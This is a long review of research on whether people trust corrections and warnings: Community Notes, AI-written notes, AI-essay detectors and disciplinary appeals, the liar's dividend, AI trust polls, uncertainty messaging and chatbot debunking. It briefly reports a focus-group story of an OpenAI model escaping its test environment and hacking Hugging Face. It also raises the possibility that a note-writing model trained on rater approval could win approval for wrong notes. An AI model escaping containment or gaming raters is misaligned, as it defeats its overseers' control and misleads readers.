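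It is less clear that readers trust notes because of the rule that people with opposing views must agree on them. In the survey experiment from *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people trusted notes with explanations slightly more than bare flags from experts, but trusted bare flags from other users slightly less. The gain therefore seems to have come from the explanation, not from who wrote it. It was smallest, at 2.3 percentage points over an expert flag, when Trump supporters read a correction of a post that suited their side. The community flag didn't mention the agreement between opposing views, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing about it would have increased trust.

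### What notes do to reposts and deletions

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the later difference between the post and its control.

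After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1 percent lower than in the control, likes 44.1 percent lower and views 13.5 percent lower. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only 11.6 percent. The paper's figures imply that about 85 percent of these posts' reposts came before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut total reposts by about a quarter, while those that took more than 47 hours made almost no difference.

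A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), covers about 20 months of English-language posts. Half of the notes that X displayed appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post, but an average post got half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. X displayed 10.1 percent of all proposed notes. The published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, estimates that a displayed note reduced later reposts by 61.2 percent. This differs from Slaughter's estimate mostly because the studies cover different dates. For the months that both cover, Chuai's estimates run from 46 to 55 percent, and they rose in later months.

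Labels can have a large effect on each labeled post but only a small effect on the platform as a whole. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that Chuai's team also found no effect on overall engagement with misinformation. Requiring opponents to agree contributes to this, because agreement takes time and often isn't reached on the most divisive subjects. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, concluded from more than a year of data that the features that make the system credible also limit its use against polarizing content.

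Notes also lead people to delete their own posts. People whose posts receive notes might differ from other users, so researchers compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. These posts should be nearly alike in other respects. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that users had deleted 15.8 percent of posts with notes scoring between 0.40 and 0.41, compared with 8.6 percent of posts with notes scoring between 0.38 and 0.39. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* used the same kind of comparison. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, it found that a public note made deletion 32 percent more likely.

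An author who deletes a post may still believe it. Slaughter and colleagues likewise warn that fewer reposts and likes may mean only that people have become less willing to support a post in public, although they mention that an internal analysis by X found that notes also reduced agreement with the posts. Reputation would matter less to someone reading alone, which may be why notes reduced views much less than they reduced reposts.

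Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful, yet notes reduced later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for left-leaning posts. This suggests that the distrust right-leaning readers express in surveys is a poor guide to what they do when they see a note. It doesn't show that they are easier to persuade, because the two sets of posts differed in other ways.

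All these estimates apply to an unusual group of posts. A post gets a visible note only if enough contributors see it, someone finds a source, and contributors from opposing camps agree on the note. In Chuai's data, posts with displayed notes had a median of 432 reposts, compared with 258 for posts whose notes stayed hidden. Some hidden notes were probably wrong, and the accurate posts they were attached to may spread differently from false ones. Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they used only comparison posts whose notes had scored well, which eases this concern. But no adjustment can show how a note would affect a post on which the two camps can't agree, and most disputed AI safety verdicts would face that kind of disagreement. The data also can't show whether readers put more trust in the many false posts that never get a note.

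X has also run a randomized test, which avoids the problem of comparing different posts. Seeing a note made individual users 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost misinformation. This effect is smaller than the field estimates, but the two needn't match, because each person who doesn't repost also keeps the post from reaching others who might have shared it.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began accepting notes written by AI systems. Human contributors still rate them, and the rating form identifies them as AI-generated. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 such notes by late March 2026. X had displayed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. On political subjects, it had displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes and 5.7 percent of human notes.

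The comparison favors the AI writers, because they choose from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people write notes about anything. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones, reversing the earlier result. But this comparison is unfair to the AI, which could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

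To avoid both problems, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. They also analyzed all 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggest that the AI notes did better because they used more neutral language and better sources. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

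A correct verdict can still annoy people who see no reason for it. When raters found an AI note unhelpful, their most common reason, given about half the time, was that the post didn't need one. R Street cites a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

X's own AI writer wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. By September, 86 percent more notes were displayed each day than just before AI writers arrived. The company trained one of the writer's models on what contributors had previously found helpful, and another model discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. A further check compares the note with screenshots of its sources. Such a system is very good at producing notes that both sides accept, and as long as raters can tell good corrections from bad ones, those notes will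 also tend to be true. But a model trained on raters' approval may also find wordings that lead raters to approve a mistaken note. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings and views, which would not reveal whether this happens.

AI authorship may also weaken the appeal of a system that supposedly belongs to its users. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 percent, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator objected that a project "meant to humanize trust and safety" had passed to bots and the people who run them. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes, since more of them keep appearing. That growth is evidence of what the contributors who rate notes value,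 but it doesn't show what the much larger public that reads them thinks.

Since February 2026, X has tried bringing people back into the writing by having an AI system draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions made the notes more helpful, but X displayed only 1.8 percent of the versions, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes from the same period. The main obstacle was a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer, and their raters were more politically polarized than others. About 5 percent of the suggestions objected to any use of AI. Inviting skeptics to help shape a verdict therefore does little to win acceptance if few of them take part.

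### When software accuses a student

A student accused of submitting a machine-written essay knows whether the accusation is true, so no detector score can persuade an innocent student. The university has to convince somebody else, such as a hearing panel, an outside adjudicator or a judge. They should ask how likely it is that a flagged essay is machine-written, which depends heavily on how many students submit such essays.

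Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90 percent of the machine-written ones.

| Machine-written essays | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged essays that students wrote themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4% | 180 | 392 | 69% |
| 500 | 4% | 450 | 380 | 46% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 1,800 | 320 | 15% |

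With a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 22.5, which is fairly strong evidence. But if only 1 essay in 50 is machine-written, the honest essays wrongly flagged will outnumber all the machine-written ones. Nobody knows the true share of machine-written essays. Newsday cites a survey in which almost nine in ten students said they had used AI in academic work, but that includes many uses far short of handing in a machine-written essay.

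The 4 percent rate is only illustrative. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, acknowledged in 2023 a false-alarm rate of 4 percent for individual sentences. The rate for whole essays may be quite different. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* also mentions a University of Maryland study in which another detector flagged human writing about 7 percent of the time.

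An average rate can also hide large differences between students. The law firm Archer & Greiner describes a widely cited study in which popular detectors misclassified up to 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers and almost none by native speakers. If a detector flags 61 percent of a group's honest essays and 90 percent of its machine-written ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and should raise a 5 percent suspicion to only about 7 percent. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. A panel may then mistake the second flag for confirmation.

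Recent rulings suggest that a detector score is not enough by itself. In the fall of 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave Orion Newby's history essay a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100 percent AI. Newby denied using AI and, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, submitted results from two other detection programs in his defense. The university rejected his appeal. Rutgers University's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a state judge found the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge Newby's record.

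The University of Minnesota, by contrast, won its case. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that faculty members said a student's exam answers showed signs of AI use, and that the court found substantial evidence for the expulsion. The different outcomes don't show that one student was innocent and the other guilty, because the courts applied different tests. A New York court hearing a case like Newby's asks whether the institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, while the Minnesota court asked whether the university had enough evidence. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), from a commercial website, lists one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases. According to the tracker, every decision so far has depended on whether the process was fair, and none has declared a detector unlawful.

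In England and Wales, students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a case in which the adjudicator found that a university had not properly considered a student's evidence, including "their essay planning and preparation". The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The adjudicator also sided with an international student who had received a zero after a Turnitin report. The student admitted using the writing assistant Grammarly but had thought the rules permitted it, so the dispute was partly about what counted as misconduct, which a detector cannot determine.

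Washington State University (2026) reported the same weakness in its own hearings when it told instructors that it was canceling Turnitin's detector. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of its hearing-board cases about AI ended in "not responsible" findings because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's output. Some of those students may have cheated, but the panels could not tell. The memo also describes "growing distress and anger" among students over false accusations.

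Turnitin says its score is not proof of misconduct. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025) recommends asking students about their essays and examining saved versions of the document. A student who did the work is much more likely to have a file that shows paragraphs being written and rewritten over several days. A student who cheated could fake this history by retyping the essay, but that takes effort, and they would still have to answer questions about the essay.

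This evidence is most useful if everyone knows in advance to keep it. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that universities set work in a way that hides how students produce it, then use detectors to reconstruct what happened. If they collected drafts as a normal part of an assignment, a panel would have more than a score to examine, and an honest student would have a way to answer an accusation.

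### Calling a genuine recording fake

As people learn that software can fabricate recordings, a person caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. Legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". The tactic doesn't require sophisticated technology. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

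In theory, the denial should carry almost no weight, because a politician would call a damaging recording fake whether it was genuine or not (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether it works anyway. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about one of four real political scandals from a written report or, in two of the experiments, a video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

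Both versions raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, when participants had read about the scandal. They raised support more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a plain denial. They mostly failed when the scandal was on video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two video experiments. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

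The lie didn't consistently reduce belief that the scandal had happened. Some participants apparently accepted the report and supported the politician anyway, perhaps because the denial gave them an excuse. If so, better detection would have limited effect, since these people already believed the story.

Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments by the end of 2023, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. Viewers who know how easy it is now may trust video less, so video may offer less protection than it did in these experiments.

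Detectors can also make a false claim more credible. In the dispute over Benjamin Netanyahu's café video, people who claimed that he was dead could cite a detector's mistaken verdict. Skeptics could check PolitiFact's correction by comparing the café in the video with earlier footage, but the detector gave them only a score.

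## Surveys of trust and tests of short risk messages

Hardly any member of the public can check whether a model would help a novice make a virus, whereas skeptics could compare Netanyahu's café with earlier footage. People are in the same position with most science. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that they rarely see the data behind a finding and have to decide whether to trust the methods, the people or the institution. Pollsters have asked Americans whom they trust on AI, and experimenters have tested whether changing the wording or the messenger of a short warning makes a difference.

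### Whom people say they trust

Anthropic (2026), a company with a stake in the answer, commissioned the largest of these polls, a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Gallup ran one poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and another with Bentley University. Vigers and Lall describe the first in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the second. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, ran its own poll. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* gives the dates of the first Gallup poll, and Gallup (2026) gives those of the second.

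| Poll | Dates and sample | Question (a paraphrase unless in quotation marks) | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | November 1 to December 11, 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI's development and use? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | April 25 to May 5, 2025; a national sample of adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
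| Future of Life Institute | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | Who should determine the development of advanced AI? | In order: international scientific organizations, national regulators, independent scientific organizations, AI companies |
| Gallup | May 4 to 11, 2026; 3,270 adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | "A lot" or "some": 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |

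Independent experts ranked first in both polls that offered them as a choice, but the polls asked different questions. Gallup asked who should run tests and let people pick more than one answer, and 72 percent chose independent experts. Anthropic asked whom people trust to make decisions, and only 43 percent chose them. The government's standing also depends on the wording. National regulators ranked second in the Future of Life Institute's poll, while only a fifth of Anthropic's respondents trusted "the federal government".

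Anthropic's finding that AI companies are the least trusted group is only partly an admission against interest, because the company cites the survey alongside its own proposal for compulsory independent testing. Still, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also suggests public distrust of AI companies. Of 1,690 adults polled, 43 percent thought industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they mainly protect the public.

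People have become more familiar with AI without trusting it more. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 for *Looking to the Future* (2026) and found that the share who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60 to 68 percent in a year, while trust in the technology stayed low. In the Bentley poll, trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent.

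These polls don't show why people distrust those who build AI, but *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining it. It compares American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 statements, using national samples of 1,538 to 1,716 people. The table shows average scores from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favorable.

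| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives (all statements) | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Respondents rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness. They seem to doubt AI scientists' motives and caution more than their skill, so a more accurate test may do little to reassure the public. Many respondents may have pictured company engineers when they read "AI scientists", and they might rate an academic evaluator higher.

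The small gap between liberals and conservatives helps anyone who has to convince both, but it may widen once a politician becomes the messenger. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and 1,320 from June 16 to July 19 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It asked whether the government had so far regulated AI too little, too much, or about the right amount. In the spring, 65 percent said too little, and in the summer 68 percent did, with majorities in both parties each time. But the spring poll also asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump, and 73 percent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 percent of Republicans.

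### Why stated trust is a weak guide

Anthropic asked whether people trust AI companies to make decisions, which is a question about power. Someone can answer no and still believe the companies when they report a danger. That distrust may even make a warning more convincing, because the company is then saying something against its own interest. A differently worded question also gets a more favorable answer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk. In that survey, 33 percent thought AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, and 42 percent thought they did not. The 33 percent is more than twice the share of Americans who trust the companies to decide, though the two polls covered different countries.

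The most trusted source in these polls is "independent experts", with no name, employer or funder specified. People may trust this source because they can imagine experts they would agree with. A real evaluator has a history and funders, and people who chose "independent experts" in a poll may not consider that evaluator an independent expert.

People don't necessarily act on their distrust. Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans want the White House to safety test* reports a 2026 poll in which 79 percent of Harris voters supported a White House proposal to test AI models before release and 5 percent opposed it. Presumably few of them trusted the Trump White House much. They may have thought that a test by people they distrust was better than no test, but that doesn't mean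 they would believe the results.

Individual answers are also less stable than the totals. The share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to harm the country fell only from 42 to 39 percent between spring and summer. Most respondents took part both times, but the correlation between their two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Some of them had changed their minds or had no firm view to begin with.

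### Admitting uncertainty

An evaluator may fear that admitting uncertainty will make it less credible. Some researchers share this fear, and one group argued that openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) quote this view and test it in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One group of participants saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

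The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range made the figure seem more uncertain, as it should, but did not significantly lower trust in the figure or the writers. A second experiment gave the same results for trust in the figure, but the vague sentence did not lower trust in the writers. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for an evaluator with a skeptical audience.

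Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The text said that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and the range was 10 to 34 percent. Even this wide range lowered trust in the figure only slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence could lower both. In a further study with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had just as little effect on trust when the figure was a forecast. However, Kerr and colleagues cite one study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range.

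The phrase several AI companies used about biological weapons, "could not rule out", is closer to the vague sentence than to the range. The companies can't give a range for the chance that a model leads to an attack, because nobody has a defensible one. But they could give a range for what they measured, such as how many more laboratory steps novices completed with the model's help.

Readers may not be able to tell from a range how uncertain the evaluator is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people did not see the figure as significantly more or less uncertain. Mock jurors were similarly insensitive to large differences between likelihood ratios. An evaluator therefore loses little by honestly publishing a wide range, but may also lose nothing by carelessly publishing one that is much too narrow.

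### Losing trust and regaining it

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that trust is easier to destroy than to create. This can be true even when a listener reasons calmly. Suppose a listener thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be careful, with 1 percent of verdicts wrong, or careless, with 20 percent wrong. One correct verdict raises the chance that the evaluator is careful from 50 to 55 percent, because careless evaluators are usually right too. One mistake lowers it to 5 percent. The evaluator would then need about 14 correct verdicts to return to 50 percent. That could take a decade for an evaluator that issues a few major verdicts a year, most of which are never confirmed or refuted.

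Good news can also change trust more than bad news does. In the earlier example of a company that might always announce danger, learning that the first warning was correct lowered the listener's *m* by more than learning that it was a false alarm raised it, because the listener had come to expect a false alarm. Slovic's rule should therefore apply best to sources that people already trust, and a distrusted AI company may gain more from one confirmed warning than it would lose from another mistake.

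Zhu, Yao and Jiang, in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, argue that research on the fragility of trust has neglected where the risk comes from and how people learn about it. They studied this fragility with a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who may or may not return some of it. They compared social risks with natural ones, and players who read a description of the odds with players who learned the odds from experience. The comparison between description and experience matters for AI because people mostly read about evaluators' mistakes and seldom suffer from them.

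Polls give Slovic's claim little support so far. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years and then fell by four points, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. However, a yearly average can't show how people react to a particular failure.

### When experts agree

Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change is one of the best-known techniques in science communication. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues studied what people infer from such a number in *Learning from and about scientists* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants said how likely they thought human-caused climate change was and how skilled and biased they thought the scientists were.

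Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in climate change by 0.24 points, so belief was about 11 points higher at 97 percent agreement than at 50 percent. As agreement rose, people also judged the scientists in the majority to be more skilled but more biased. Both inferences are reasonable, since experts may agree because they have all found the truth or because they are all under the same pressure. The problem of the second source is similar, because several companies with the same motive count as only one source.

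For about a quarter of participants, more agreement lowered belief on average. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 percent, belief fell for 54 percent of all participants. Some of that is probably noise, because two extra points add little information and random variation in answers would produce many small drops. Even so, an evaluator gains nothing by presenting a near-unanimous panel as unanimous.

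Orchinik and colleagues also tried to improve the scientists' image. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief in climate change by about 2 points beyond the effect of the consensus figure. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias made the scientists seem slightly more skilled but had little effect on how biased they seemed. This suggests that AI evaluators may not settle doubts about their motives by describing their conflict-of-interest policy.

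*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. The research draws on the "gateway belief" model, in which a message changes people's views by first changing how much agreement they think there is. A warning may be harder to accept than a message promoting AI's benefits. An evaluator also needs a real consensus to report. Experts disagree by decades about when the worst AI harms might arrive, so an honest consensus message would have to concern something narrower, such as whether a particular test result is sound.

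### Changing the messenger

Researchers can test whether a warning is more believable from one source than another by keeping the words the same and changing the name attached to them. In an April 2026 experiment designed to test this for AI risk, 635 Chinese adults from an online panel looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from the social network Weibo (Zhang, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science influencer. Zhang has released the raw answers but no analysis, and the dataset's description lists no funder.

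Zhang's experiment had about 106 people per source, so it can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects of this kind are smaller. Zhang measured trust in AI and trust in science before and after the post, and how credible people found the information. The listed measures don't include how likely people thought the risk was before and after the post, so readers can't calculate an effective likelihood ratio from them.

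*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports another pair of Chinese experiments, with 599 people. Participants trusted disaster warnings more when they came from the government than from an AI, and more still when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the more severe warning because they expected to regret ignoring it. Legislators may instead side with the less severe warning when a company and its critics disagree, because a legislator who restricts an industry over a false alarm loses much more than a resident who spends an afternoon preparing for a flood that never comes.

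### Jobs, children or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop leading with human extinction, because reminders of death make people defensive, and because people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

On October 20 and 21, 2025, researchers from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall,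 although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Because of where they work, the researchers have a professional interest in finding messages that mobilize people.

A forced choice shows only which messages people prefer. A message can rank last and still persuade most of its readers, and participants in this test did not report their beliefs before and after reading. Preference may not lead to action either. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

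The advice also directs evaluators to topics other than their findings. A laboratory that finds its model could help make a biological weapon can't get that finding accepted by talking about unemployment. Some of the advice would work equally well for a false alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be", though they acknowledge that such stories lead people to overestimate how often these harms occur.

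Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that people can take catastrophic risks seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence. The rounds took place on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

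For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had seemed like conjecture now seemed real. If so, the earlier obstacle was probably that people found the claim unlikely, rather than that they were reluctant to think about death, because the threat in the second script was just as deadly.

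The evidence for this strong conclusion is weak. Engagious doesn't report its sponsor, group sizes or dial scores. The second script also differed in other ways, admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction and replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The groups didn't hear the company's side of the incident. The story also supports a narrower claim than the one it was used to support, since a model breaking into a website shows that developers can lose control of a system, not that the system could kill large numbers of people.

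The executives' failure to persuade conservatives fits the model of a biased source. A listener who thinks warnings are marketing has no reason to be impressed by three warnings from people in the same business. An incident with an outside victim is harder to dismiss as marketing.

### Informing or persuading

David Spiegelhalter, one of the researchers behind the uncertainty experiments, objects to choosing words for their persuasive effect. In 2020 he, Michael Blastland and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that experts should inform people and not try to persuade them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had earlier argued that seeking more trust is the wrong aim, because people who trust the untrustworthy come to harm. She thinks sources should try to be trustworthy and give others the means to judge whether they are. Kerr and colleagues make the same distinction, calling trustworthiness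 a property of the communicator and trust an act of the receiver.

The theory of biased sources suggests there is also a practical reason for their objection. An evaluator that picks whatever message works best would pick the same message whether or not the danger was real. A listener who notices this should raise *m* and will then give the next warning less weight. Scientists who speak about risk already face a similar problem to some extent. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that such messages change how people see scientists' politics and credibility.

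The reply is that a safety verdict is meant to prevent harm, so it has failed if nobody acts on it, however carefully it is worded. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public pays little attention to an issue, organized interests decide the policy. An evaluator who publishes a balanced report and does nothing more leaves the persuading to lobbyists, who don't feel bound to be balanced.

Both sides can accept much of what works in these experiments. Giving a range instead of a vague caveat makes a finding more credible and more informative, and so does describing a real incident accurately. The two sides disagree when the more persuasive version is less accurate, as when an audience hears about a rare tragedy and assumes it is common. In those cases Spiegelhalter and O'Neill seem to have the better argument, at least for evaluators, who need people to keep believing them, though a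 campaigner with a single bill to pass might reasonably choose differently.

The need to persuade the general public may also be smaller than campaigners think. In Verasight's poll, 89 percent of Americans supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent supported giving the federal government the authority to block a risky one. Engagious found that its groups favored all six of its proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. However, these majorities have not accepted a verdict on a specific model when accepting it has a downside.

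Many people also want a say in what to do about the facts. In Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 2,519 adults said in October 2025 that 57 percent of the debate over AI policy should concern science and 42 percent the public's values. If an evaluator keeps a finding separate from any recommendation, a legislator can reject the recommendation without denying the finding.

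## What extended argument does to firm disbelievers

A short warning doesn't answer a skeptic's objections. If someone has read that a safety test was rigged, repeating the verdict tells them nothing about whether it was. Researchers have tested whether answering such objections at length works better, usually with people who believe conspiracy theories. Psychologists have long considered these people nearly immune to evidence.

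### Eight minutes with a chatbot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each account in a brief statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to one of two three-round conversations with the model. In the treatment group, the model received the person's reasons and tried to refute them. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI. Conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

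In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the first experiment, 27 percent of the treated believers rated their theory below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief had not significantly recovered 10 days or two months later. Even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by about 6 points. It fell further among people with more trust in AI and in institutions, but still fell by roughly 10 points among those with minimal trust in AI.

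The published percentages imply that the average treated believer's rating in the first experiment fell from about 82 to about 65. If these ratings are probabilities, the odds in favor of the theory fell from 4.7:1 to 1.8:1, so the conversation was equivalent to evidence against the theory with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. That is a large effect for an eight-minute conversation, but the average believer still thought the theory was probably true.

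In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released correction data that September, which cut the main sample from 2,190 believers to 2,044 and still show a reduction in belief of about 20 percent, lasting two months. The detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

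### Whether the facts or the conversation did the work

A chatbot that refutes a conspiracy theory is also patient, polite and attentive. To find out which of these mattered, *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. The chatbot still weakened belief in the conspiracy theory when it announced that it meant to change the person's mind, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. This effect disappeared only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without giving any counterevidence.

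Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, got a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. Conversations that appealed to a participant's values worked no better than conversations that gave plain information. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and belief fell most among the participants who had been most convinced.

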